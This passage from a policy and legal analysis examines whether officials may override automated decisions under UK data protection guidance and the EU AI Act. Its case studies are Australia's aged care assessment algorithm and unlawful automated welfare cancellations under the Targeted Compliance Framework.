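The draft guidance also limits what counts as a decision. In the ICO's view, a system makes no decision if it only applies a rule set by a human, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. But it does make a decision if it profiles claimants to work out whether they are entitled to a benefit and how much to pay them. Petra's program falls between these examples, since it averages three months of earnings and compares the result with a limit. If it only applies a rule, the porter gets none of the safeguards for automated decisions, and software could fall outside the law because it applies its rules rigidly. Yet the ICO also says that designing a system is not meaningful involvement,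 because the design work comes long before any decision about a particular person. The ICO could reconcile these positions by limiting the exemption to rules that need no assessment of anyone's circumstances.

Article 22C requires an agency that uses solely automated decisions to tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human intervention, which follows a solely automated decision when the person asks for it, from human involvement, which happens while the decision is being made. Organisations must act on a request within a month, or three months if it is complex.

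Under the draft, the organisation "must" ensure a review in which it could change the decision, but the individual reviewer only "should" have discretion and authority to alter it. An agency might therefore meet the mandatory requirement by letting Petra examine the porter's complaint and pass it to a manager who really can change the decision. At Petra's agency, the manual also stops team leaders from changing decisions, so nobody could provide the intervention that Article 22C requires. The porter could complain to the regulator, but Petra would still be unable to act until someone changed the manual.

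The law is also unclear on whether a human has to remake the decision. Shoosmiths asks whether the agency could satisfy the right to human intervention by rerunning the software with inputs that a person had checked, and says that guidance and case law will have to settle the point. A second run with the correct earnings would be enough for the porter, but it would not help someone whose case depends on a judgement that the program cannot make.

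These safeguards do not cover decision support, so a claimant has no right under Article 22C to human intervention once an official is meaningfully involved, however heavily that official relied on a score. This gives agencies a reason to describe a review as meaningful. Shoosmiths notes that in 2023 the ICO reported no concerns about automated decisions on benefits and housing, largely because it had found none made without human involvement. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) cited evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful involvement inconsistently.

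People can still object under Article 21 to a public body's use of their data for a public task, and the body must stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. Someone has to consider the objection, but that person may defend the agency's general practice without reconsidering the individual result. A claimant refused by an official who relied on a score will usually do better with an ordinary appeal.

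Ministers can also change the test, because the new articles let the Secretary of State specify kinds of case that do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A regulation could in principle classify a review as meaningful even if the reviewer had little power to change the decision, and the safeguards would then no longer apply.

The weight that the ICO's list of criteria will carry is also uncertain. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the older guidance stands until the regulator finishes the new version. The consultation closed on 29 May, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. By then a new body, the Information Commission, had taken over the ICO's functions. It must also prepare a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's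 *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, that code is not expected to take effect before 2027. For now, a reviewer arguing that she must have authority to alter decisions can cite a regulator's draft and older guidelines, but no words in the statute.

### The AI Act's button and the person who may press it

The EU's AI Act uses language closer to override. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, including AI that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* records that the EU adopted an amendment on 29 June 2026. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. The original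 Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and stop it safely. Under Article 14(4)(d), they must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

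Roughly, the provider must build in a way to override results, and the deployer must give someone the authority to use it. If Petra's agency bought a system with no way to reject a result, the provider would have failed in its duty. If the system let staff change results but the agency's manual forbade everyone to do so, the agency would be at fault. An agency that builds its own system takes on both duties.

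According to Shoosmiths, the AI Act emphasizes design because it regulates products before they reach users and leaves the work of public authorities to other laws. Article 14 can therefore require systems to be designed so that an official is able to reject their output, without determining what the official may put in its place.

"Authority" in Article 26(2) could mean authority over the system, so that Petra may set its recommendation aside without asking a manager, or authority over the legal outcome, so that she may grant the supplement. The context favours the first reading, since the article is about assigning people to oversee the system. But a benefits officer who can only discard a recommendation, and must then leave the claim undecided, is not much of a safeguard. The agency would need to ensure that someone with delegated power under benefits law decides the claim. The Act requires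 public bodies to assess how some high-risk systems will affect people's rights and to cover human oversight in that assessment. An agency that did this carefully would have to find out who holds the power to decide claims.

Much government software will fall outside the Act, whose definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. Petra's program seems to be one of these. The high-risk rules also exempt some AI that performs only a preparatory task. The European rule that refers most plainly to override may therefore not apply to the program that refused the porter.

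### A reviewer with authority and a benefit with a fixed amount

Suppose Petra's agency is in an EU country and the high-risk rules now apply. The agency has replaced its program with a learned model that sorts payroll entries into ordinary and exceptional payments. To comply with data protection law, it has also removed the ban in its manual and authorised Petra in writing to change any result she thinks is wrong.

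The porter earns €1,500 a month and received €480 in back pay. The model classed the back pay as ordinary, which raised his three-month average to €1,660, above the limit of €1,600. The regulations set the supplement at €400 less a fifth of average earnings above €1,000, so on his usual wages he should get €300. But his landlord has just raised the rent, and he asks Petra for €400.

| What the porter might ask for | Can Petra do it? | Reason |
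|---|---|---|
| Leave out the back pay | Yes | The regulations exclude exceptional payments, and the model misclassified this one |
| Replace the refusal with €300 | Yes | The formula gives this amount once the earnings are right |
| Add €100 for the higher rent | No | The formula counts earnings and leaves no choice about the amount |
| Record his wages as €1,000, which would produce €400 | No | She would be entering a false fact to get round the formula |

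Petra clearly has the authority that data protection law demands over the refusal, because she can change it. Whether she has it over the amount depends on what being able to change a decision means. If it means being able to replace a wrong result with the right one, she has enough authority, because she could correct any miscalculation. She has none if it means having a real choice, and the British draft guidance is closer to this reading because it calls for "discretion" as well as authority. On this second reading, no official who administers a fixed amount could be meaningfully involved, even if she worked out every figure herself.

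The second reading would not help the porter get his €400. It would make his award a solely automated decision, which the agency could still take if national law authorised it and suitably protected him. In Britain he would gain a right to human intervention, but the regulator would again expect the reviewer to have discretion, which the regulations give to nobody. The narrower reading, under which authority means the power to reach the lawful result, seems better because it does not require this discretion.

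The AI Act does not help him either. Petra may override the AI completely by disregarding its output and applying the formula to the payslips by hand, but the answer is still €300. Under Article 26(3), the deployer's duties do not affect its other obligations under national law, including paying benefits at the fixed rate.

An EU regulation prevails over a national rule that conflicts with it, as a lawyer for the porter might point out, but the agency can obey both here. It can let Petra correct everything the formula allows her to correct and still pay the fixed amount. Article 22 governs how an organisation may use personal data to reach a decision, while each country sets its own benefit rates. Treating this procedural safeguard as a power to pay more than Parliament or a minister has allowed would require a much bolder reading.

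The lawyer would have a much stronger case against the old manual, because an agency that tells staff to accept every result can hardly claim that they are meaningfully involved. Data protection law gives the agency a strong reason to withdraw such an instruction. But the agency owes its duty under that law to the porter, and Petra cannot treat it as delegating authority to her.

Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose conditions for human oversight the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts, treat the means to intervene and the agency to do so as separate requirements. By agency they mean that the overseer must be able to override the system when appropriate. This matches the distinction between having an override button and having the legal power to use it. Their conditions don't settle whether it is ever "appropriate" to depart from a correct calculation under a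 harsh rule, which is a question for benefits law.

### Operators who have authority only on paper

The EDPS paper is about practice and does not interpret the law. It examines common assumptions about human oversight and explains why they are often wrong. Two of them directly concern override: that the people supervising a system have the authority to depart from it, and that they have the means. The paper's cases illustrate these problems but do not show how common they are.

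On authority, the EDPS points to operators' fear of the consequences of overriding, which resembles the fear of blame the NSW Ombudsman described, and to their feeling unqualified to question the system. Its main example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and an external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The group lacked authority over a national scheme, so the example is little evidence of whether an official could have changed a single student's grade.

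The paper comes closest to the problem of unclear permission in its discussion of operators who do not know what to do. Many organisations install a system without explaining when staff should step in, so staff may be unsure whether they are permitted to challenge a result. Its example is a tool in the Basque Country that predicts serious violence by a partner. Judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the tool's scores and were uncertain how to use them. As the EDPS describes it, their doubt was more about what the scores meant than about what the law allowed.

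A footnote in the EDPS paper defines an operator as a trained person with enough authority to override the system. Someone without that authority is therefore not an operator, and an agency that relies on her has no human oversight. This definition is stricter than the wording of Article 22 and would be harder to satisfy by having someone merely sign off on decisions. Even so, authority is not sufficient. When police officers in Durham, England, used a tool that predicted reoffending, they kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. Where operators rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS wants organisations to treat it as if it were deciding alone. This is close to the Court of Justice's approach in the SCHUFA case.

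Poland is the most useful example for judging whether clearer legal authority would be enough. Between 2014 and 2019, its job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when or how to use that authority. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Better guidelines might have helped advisers who were unsure of themselves, but would have done less for those whose managers had already told them not to override the algorithm.

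## Australia's aged care assessment tool, 2025 to 2026

The software used by Australia's aged care assessors still has an override function, but the federal health department says that since 1 November 2025 the law has not let them use it to change a person's level of ongoing help at home. Polish job advisers, by contrast, had legal authority to change an algorithm's result, though some of their managers told them not to. Internal papers, a Senate bill and a Commonwealth Ombudsman investigation document the Australian dispute in unusual detail, which makes it possible to examine whether assessors accepted results they disagreed with because the law was unclear or because it clearly prohibited them from changing those results.

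### From an interview to a funding level

The Support at Home program pays for care that helps older people stay at home instead of moving into a residential facility. An assessor interviews each applicant and records the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). Outside organisations carry out the assessments under five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's web page *Aged care single assessment system*.

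An algorithm then turns the entries into a funding level. In papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, officials describe three layers. The first considers what the person can do, and the second considers how well her existing help meets her needs. The third covers "compounding factors", which make her situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help. It uses regression equations, formulas that weight each relevant entry and add up the results.

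Suppose two widows both need help with washing and dressing, and neither has anyone to provide it. The first two layers would treat them alike. If one also has a condition that counts as compounding, the equations could move her to a higher level. The assessor decides what to enter and which of the tool's 11 clinical tests to use, but makes no separate judgement about the level.

Support at Home has eight levels. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an April 2026 analysis, puts annual funding at A$10,731 for level 1 and A$78,106 for level 8. An error of one level can change a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. The algorithm can also place someone in the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, which offers more basic help, or classify them as ineligible for ongoing support. A separate algorithm sets their priority in the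 queue.

The April analysis also explains why an experienced assessor might reasonably disagree with a result. Ideally, the designers of such a tool would record the care that people actually receive and check whether people at each level do well with it. The analysis found no public evidence that anyone had done this for the IAT. Instead, experts used the answers to estimate how much support a person would need, and experts often differ. According to the analysis, each of the 11 tests also has its own error rate, and these errors compound when the tool combines them. But errors in separate tests can also partly cancel out, so the error rates are a reason to test the algorithm, not proof that its levels are wrong.

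### What the 22,000 trial assessments tested

The department built the algorithm on data from a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments, a number it has repeatedly cited in the algorithm's defence. The released papers include an independent review of the trial by the consultancy Taylor Fry. Taylor Fry considered whether the data were complete, reliable and representative enough to build a classification system on, but it did not review the modelling.

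The department had not yet decided how far a human would keep final responsibility for funding decisions. Taylor Fry understood that it would first test the model substantially and use the results to decide. The consultants treated this flexibility as an important consideration in their opinion. They did not assess whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, which they considered outside their scope. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before using it to determine funding, and urged the department to validate the data further.

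The trial produced little data from some of the scales and tests. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales, or fewer than about 660 people for each. The consultants thought this was probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for using them. Assessors also rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were.

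The trial could therefore show that assessors could collect usable answers from many older people, but not that the resulting level was reliable enough to bind an assessor who disagreed. Aged Care Guide, a website about aged care services, reports that senators later learned at a hearing that the algorithm had never been trialled before its launch. This is consistent with the department's figure, because the 2023 trial gathered the data that the department later used to build the algorithm.

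### Sections 65 and 78 and rule 81-10

On 14 October 2025, two and a half weeks before the Aged Care Act 2024 took effect, a senior official in the department sent a colleague some "dot points on override" summarising the legal basis for each decision. Under section 65 of the Act, an assessment delegate (a person with delegated power to decide) approves someone's access to funded services. Under section 78, the delegate decides the classification level and must follow the criteria, methods or procedures prescribed by the Aged Care Rules 2025. Section 81-10 of the Rules defines the criteria for each level of home support.

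On this account, a delegate has much less choice than the British ministry that decided whether to pay for British Oxygen's cylinders. If the criteria lead to level 3, she cannot lawfully choose level 4, and the rule against fettering discretion does not help her. If she must adopt whatever level the algorithm returns, the software fixes the outcome and the decision is automated, even though she formally makes it and the arrangement looks like decision support.

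Some Australian statutes specify when a human may replace a computer's decision, as section 495B of the Migration Act does. The department cited no such clause in the parts of its papers that it released. The Ombudsman later found that assessors had no authority under current law to replace the system's decisions, and recommended legislation to give them that authority. He evidently did not think that any provision on computer decisions in the Aged Care Act covered a result that an assessor considers clinically wrong.

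### The reversal of October 2025

The department's guide of May 2025 allowed assessors to adjust the tool's results. Version 8 of its assessment manual, already revised to reflect the new Act, apparently did not rule this out for ongoing home support. The restriction on adjusting those results appeared among the key changes in version 8.1. The department may therefore have changed its reading of the new law, or noticed a consequence of it, only shortly before the law took effect.

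Thirteen days before launch, officials were still discussing guidance on the tool's results. In an email on Sunday 19 October, one of them commented on a list of example scenarios and wrote that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department withheld much of the exchange as legally privileged, so the scenarios and the issue remain unknown. The email shows that officials were having trouble writing instructions that fitted the law. It does not prove that they thought the law was ambiguous, since they may all have agreed that an authority was missing.

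The department planned to release version 8.1 on 31 October, the day before the Act took effect. Under the new manual, assessors could override the tool to recommend short-term services, such as restorative or end-of-life care. They could also recommend residential care if they were not also recommending ongoing home support. They could not move someone from one ongoing level to another, such as from level 3 to level 4.

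Officials prepared a script for telephone calls to the assessment organisations that day. If the tool returned level 5, the assessor had to accept it, because the criteria in rule 81-10 were "prescriptive". The script described the change as based on "clear legal guidance". An accompanying set of answers made no exception for First Nations people but encouraged assessors to use culturally appropriate tests.

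Lawyers may well have settled the question between 19 and 31 October, in which case the guidance was clear by the time assessors heard of it. The department has not released the advice. Assessors received an unambiguous instruction at very short notice, with a reference to a rule but little else they could use to check it.

According to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, released emails show that the department warned the aged care minister, Sam Rae, three days before the tool's launch that assessors would have no power to override it. A campaign page is weak evidence, but the warning would fit the timing of the other papers.

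### The button that stayed in the software

The department kept the override function because assessors still needed it for short-term and residential care. The software would prompt assessors for a reason when they used it. From 1 November, the department planned to monitor overrides regularly and, as part of managing each assessment organisation's contract, to raise with the organisation any that did not follow the guidance.

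Officials promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted. But an assessor who raised someone's level could still expect the department to discuss it with her employer, which depended on the department for the contract. She had good reason to avoid that discussion, however well she understood the law. The monitoring records would show how many assessors tried to change an ongoing level after the department had told them not to. If such attempts were common at first and stopped after calls from the department, supervision would be a more likely reason for the change than legal doubt.

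The ban applied only to the result. Officials anticipated the complaint that they were removing clinical judgement, and answered that assessors would use it when completing the tool. They also kept a procedure for mistakes, which requires a delegate to request a correction within 42 days of the original decision. The inputs can therefore be corrected if, for example, an assessor has recorded that a man can climb stairs when he cannot.

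But an assessor who chooses the entries and must accept the resulting level has an incentive to misstate them. She could describe the man as slightly less mobile than he is to reach level 4. The department would not detect this concealed override by monitoring the button. None of the released papers shows how often assessors do this, if at all.

### The equations outside the Rules

In the email of 19 October, an official also pointed out that the Rules set out the first two layers of the algorithm but omit the regression equations in the third. This omission complicates the department's legal position, though the official did not present it as a defect. The email was about whether outside experts could examine the algorithm. The official thought they could, because it was "not a black box model", and noted that the department had taken the same approach with the algorithm that classifies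 people in residential care.

Yet the omission of the equations from the Rules makes it harder to argue that rule 81-10 alone dictates every level. A delegate must follow what the Rules prescribe, but she must accept a level produced by equations outside them only if some other provision requires it.

Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, raised a related objection in March. The departmental guide for assessors contained the ban and cited rule 81-10, but the senator pointed out that the rule does not mention overriding assessments. Scarr, who sits on the Senate committee that scrutinises such rules, said the committee had seen no suggestion that guidelines would ban overrides. This is a fair complaint about how openly the department introduced the ban, but it is less persuasive as an interpretation of the rule. A rule that fixes the criteria for each level can exclude other levels without mentioning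 overrides, just as a law that sets the pension age can stop officials from paying pensions to younger people without saying so.

The missing equations are a better argument. The department could reply that the Rules authorise the method in general terms and leave the detail to the tool, or that the Rules give a delegate no power to substitute her own estimate of a compounding factor. Either reply might succeed, but neither would mean that the software's result is always the lawful one.

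Suppose an assessor expects level 4 for a man with Parkinson's disease, but the tool returns level 3. Her legal position depends on the reason for the difference:

- If she entered his mobility wrongly, the delegate can request a correction.
- If the entries are right but the code misapplies the criteria in the Rules, the delegate has a strong argument that the law requires level 4, although the manual tells her to accept level 3.
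- If the code follows the Rules and level 3 is simply too little for him, she has no power to give him more.
- If the difference comes from the regression equations, competent lawyers could disagree about whether she is bound.

An assessor would rarely know which of these had happened, because the equations were not public in November 2025 and her screen would show the same result in the last three cases. The Ombudsman's conclusion that assessors cannot replace results is the best available reading of the scheme as a whole, but it does not bind a court, which might treat a coding error differently from a harsh rule.

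### What the requests for review show

The department's answer for people who disagreed with their level was an internal review, which they had to request within 28 days of receiving the decision. People made 989 requests after the November launch, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The department had finalised 606 by early June 2026, with the outcomes that Aged Care Guide reports:

| Outcome | Requests |
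|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not in any published category | 65 |
| Total finalised | 606 |

The published categories add up to 541 requests, which leaves 65 unexplained. Reviewers changed 132 (59%) of the 224 decisions that they either changed or affirmed. That share would be 46% if they affirmed all 65 of the unexplained cases, and 68% if they changed them all.

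The 59% covers only cases where people asked for a review because they thought a decision was wrong, so it does not measure the algorithm's overall error rate. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If they continued at a similar pace, fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review. The totals also do not show why reviewers changed a decision or whether the person ended up with more funding. If a reviewer corrected a wrong entry, the algorithm may have worked as intended.

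The figure could also miss errors. If rule 81-10 binds assessors, it presumably binds the department's reviewers too, so they would have to affirm a level that followed the Rules but left someone without enough care. Some of the 215 people who withdrew may have given up strong cases, while others may have obtained a new assessment. People who do not know how the algorithm reached their level are also badly placed to challenge it, as the April analysis in the Hindustan Times points out.

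The increase in requests is hard to interpret for similar reasons. A new program with new funding levels would have produced disputes anyway, and the publicity probably encouraged more. Some of the increase may have come from disagreements that assessors could previously have settled during the assessment. Review was a poor replacement for settling them then, because the older person had to notice the problem and act within four weeks.

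### The Senate's override bill

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that the office at first examined complaints about the tool without directly investigating the algorithm, a distinction critics thought absurd. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) reports that two human rights commissioners supported the investigation and wanted human oversight and accessible review. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter asking for human oversight to be restored.

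The government responded first to complaints about waiting times, with a "rapid review" of how the tool set priorities. The Weekly SOURCE (2026), a trade publication, confirmed in June that this review would not cover human oversight. Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, then introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026.

According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would let assessors vary a result if, in their clinical judgement, it was inaccurate. Assessment notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since November 2025 could seek a reassessment. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes a narrower power, under which assessors could overturn a result if they believed the tool had under-identified a person's needs or priority.

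On that narrower description, assessors could raise a level but not lower one, as with overrides under section 495B of the Migration Act. This protects applicants from being marked down by an assessor, but every use of the power costs money, so the government would have to find additional funds or make other people wait longer.

The Senate passed the bill on 2 July. According to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), the party co-sponsored it with the Coalition, the main opposition, and the independent senator David Pocock. By then, the industry body Ageing Australia had collected more than 150 examples of what it considered incorrect results. Those examples show the kinds of case that worry providers, but they leave out people whose results were right because the body was collecting complaints.

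The governing Labor Party opposed the bill. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae promised the government would design its own mechanism for contested results over the Australian winter. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee human review. The minister could withdraw or narrow an administrative arrangement without asking Parliament. A stronger legal argument for legislation is that a promise of oversight does not by itself authorise anyone to depart from criteria that the Rules make binding.

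### The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026

In a 104-page report published in October, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He concluded that a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system's fairness and consistency. According to Orange City Life, he said that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created, "nor did it understand what legal framework it was meant to create". This criticism goes beyond bad drafting and suggests that officials had not settled what powers assessors and the algorithm were each supposed to have.

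According to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, a French account of the report, assessors use their judgement to collect information, prepare a support plan and approve some services. They cannot replace the automated result on eligibility, funding or priority, even if they think it clinically inappropriate. In one complaint, a woman with a progressive neurological disease faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. A single complaint cannot show how often people face such waits because assessors cannot change a priority category.

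According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the report also found that the department did not ensure that assessment organisations met the quality controls in their contracts, or check whether every assessor had the required clinical qualifications. This counts against the algorithm, which cannot produce reliable levels from poor entries, but also against the case for override, which relies on assessors having the clinical judgement to justify departing from the tool.

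Anderson called the IAT a "technological black box", a description the official had rejected a year earlier. Both could be right, because the official meant that experts could understand the algorithm if given it, while Anderson was concerned that the public had no adequate explanation of how the tool turned entries into results. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson thought it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations on automated decisions from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme that miscalculated welfare debts.

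The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Anderson said that many of the results he had heard about were inappropriate, but he based that judgement on complaints. His findings show that the department could not justify its confidence in the tool, but they leave open whether the results would be more accurate if assessors could override them.

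The department defended the tool mainly as a way to ensure consistency. It argued that aged care funds are limited and that standard criteria distribute them equitably, giving people with similar needs similar support. It also said that changes to the algorithm were informed by 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He also stressed how much the results affect older people's wellbeing, independence and living circumstances.

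His answer on the trials is convincing, particularly because the department's own reviewers had not assessed whether the system could work without a human decision-maker. The argument about limited funds is harder to dismiss, because if assessors in one region raised levels generously, people elsewhere with the same needs might receive less or wait longer. But the department already planned to monitor use of the existing button, so it could check for this by comparing how often different organisations use the power.

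Of Anderson's ten recommendations, the most important for override was that Parliament should let assessment delegates substitute a decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Delegates could then depart from results that followed the Rules exactly, as well as correct mistakes. For example, the man with Parkinson's disease could receive level 4 even if the criteria correctly produced level 3.

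### The government's route for exceptional cases

The department merely noted that recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government had announced a new review route on 16 October, ten days before the Ombudsman's report. EconoTimes reports that the route is for exceptional circumstances and should begin in January 2027. An independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities should reach Parliament in the first half of 2027.

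Under the planned process, an assessor who thinks a result is wrong would escalate it to the department. Anderson doubted that this would be enough and wanted assessors to be able to correct clinically inappropriate results themselves. Escalation takes time, which matters to people who may be very ill, and the "exceptional" criterion could exclude someone with a common condition whom the algorithm regularly places one level too low.

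The route also needs a legal basis. If section 78 requires every classification to follow the Rules, an official in Canberra has no more discretion than a delegate in the field. She could correct a wrong entry or a coding error, but she could not give the man with Parkinson's disease more than the criteria allow. To let her do so, the government would have to add an exception to the Rules, if the Act permits one, or persuade Parliament to amend the Act.

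In late November a Senate committee called for immediate legislative change to allow overrides. Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* describes support from across the political spectrum and concern that the priority-setting mechanism left too little flexibility during assessment. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, calls the committee's report an interim one.

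The Senate's bill had not become law by then. It must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and the petition against algorithm-only assessments accused the government of blocking it there. Parliament has since held its last sitting day of the year, so the bill cannot pass before 2027. The manual's ban on changing ongoing levels still applies.

### Who was in doubt about the law

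The strongest evidence of legal uncertainty comes from October 2025, when the officials writing the guidance were still discussing "the authority issue" less than two weeks before launch. The Ombudsman later concluded that the department had not understood its own framework. This kind of uncertainty can leave errors uncorrected even if no assessor hesitates, because officials who do not realise that their rules will bind assessors have no reason to ask for an override clause while Parliament is still considering the legislation.

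From 1 November, the manual clearly required assessors to accept the tool's ongoing level, and the Ombudsman agreed that they had no authority to replace it. An assessor who accepted level 3 for someone she thought needed level 4 may have been worried about her employer's contract, or may have been following the instruction. A clearer statement of the existing law would not have helped in either case, because the law would still have barred her from choosing level 4.

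Some legal doubt remains about results that depend on equations outside the Rules or on code that misapplies the Rules. But the released papers and public complaints do not show that this doubt kept assessors from overriding results. Assessors objected that the department had forbidden them to do so.

The months before November 2025 would provide a better test, because assessors were then allowed to adjust the results of an earlier version of the tool. Records from that period could show how often they disagreed with it. But the ban took effect at the same time as the new program and the new Act, so even a sharp fall in overrides could not be attributed to the ban alone.

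## Other investigations where law, manual and software disagreed

Aged care assessors knew they could not change a person's level because the department had told them so. In April 2022 Parliament gave officials who penalised unemployed Australians a choice about whether to cancel payments, but for more than two years nobody told the officials about it or changed the software. Inquiries and court cases elsewhere describe other ways officials came to follow a result that the law did not require. Unclear law played a different part in each.

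### A new discretion in Australian welfare law

Most people on unemployment payments in Australia have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and do similar tasks. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, they get demerits if they fail to do so without a valid reason, and after enough demerits they enter a "penalty zone". There, the first failure costs them a week's payment and the second costs two weeks. After the third, their payments are cancelled, and they must wait four weeks and reapply. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy. Private job agencies record most of the failures, and officials at Services Australia, which pays benefits, decide on the penalties.

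Until April 2022, under section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act, an official "must" impose the penalty of cancellation for a third failure unless the person had a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to consider whether cancellation was right in the person's circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

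The software allowed for only the first question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in August 2025 that when an official did not accept the excuse and recorded the failure, the system cancelled the payment at once. Suppose someone forgets a morning appointment and arrives that afternoon. Forgetting may not be a reasonable excuse, so a conscientious official would record the failure and the payment would stop. The official could prevent this only by accepting an excuse she did not think was reasonable, which would be a concealed override.

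The agencies made 985 of these cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. In a second report that December, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that 46% of the people who lost payments were First Nations people, compared with 16% of those using the job agencies' services. Almost a quarter of the people who lost payments had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

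### Why officials did not use the discretion

The new provision was reasonably clear, and the explanatory memorandum described the choice broadly. But the memorandum also indicated that practice would not change, because DEWR believed the amendment only made the statute match what officials already did.

DEWR's policy team thought the department's lawyers knew that the software cancelled payments automatically. The lawyers, who had never meant the amendment to support automation, thought the policy team understood it. Services Australia came closest to catching the mistake. In April 2021 it asked DEWR what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the process in the staff guide would stay the same and that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts. The Ombudsman found no record of Services Australia raising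 the matter again.

Officials' instructions therefore did not change, and the Ombudsman found that officials never considered whether to use the discretion. Neither report describes an official who noticed the new power but decided against using it because she was unsure whether she could. Officials had apparently not been told about the power, so fear of acting unlawfully cannot explain why they did not use it.

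Services Australia's quality checkers missed the error for a similar reason. They looked for decisions that the legislation did not support, but the agency assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful. Outside lawyers found the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. It did not pause automatic decisions under a related section until September, and another 45 people lost payments in the meantime.

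Legal doubt did prolong the harm in those last months, though it was at head office. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, but thought DEWR knew enough to act once it had the draft advice. DEWR continued until July, leaving job seekers to bear the risk that it was breaking the law.

### How many cancellations the discretion might have prevented

DEWR's compensation process is rare evidence of how much difference an unused discretion can make. The department chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if officials had applied the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964 people, and 604 had received a total of $872,963.80. So on the department's own assessment, lawful use of the discretion would have prevented about two-thirds of the cancellations.

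This probably overstates what officials would have done at the time. DEWR's reviewers knew that the department was at fault, while an official in 2022 would have been deciding whether to excuse a failure that had just happened. Even if the law and the software had both let her weigh the person's circumstances, she would often have known little about them. The Ombudsman observed interviews in which the job agencies' background notes were minimal and generic. In one quarter of 2024, 61% of findings that someone was not capable of meeting the requirements resulted from newly disclosed information.

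The Ombudsman considered the compensation process itself unfair because it made people find old records to prove losses that the agencies had caused. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it. The Point (2026) reported that the government had allocated $44 million, largely for human decision-makers, to fix known problems in the framework. Those decision-makers will also need reliable software, but the consultancy Deloitte, in a review completed in June 2025, could give no assurance about the integrity of the existing system's decisions.

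### Robodebt's legal doubts

The department's lawyers did not consider how the amendment would affect the Targeted Compliance Framework's software. In Robodebt, government lawyers identified the legal problem before the scheme began, but it went ahead anyway.

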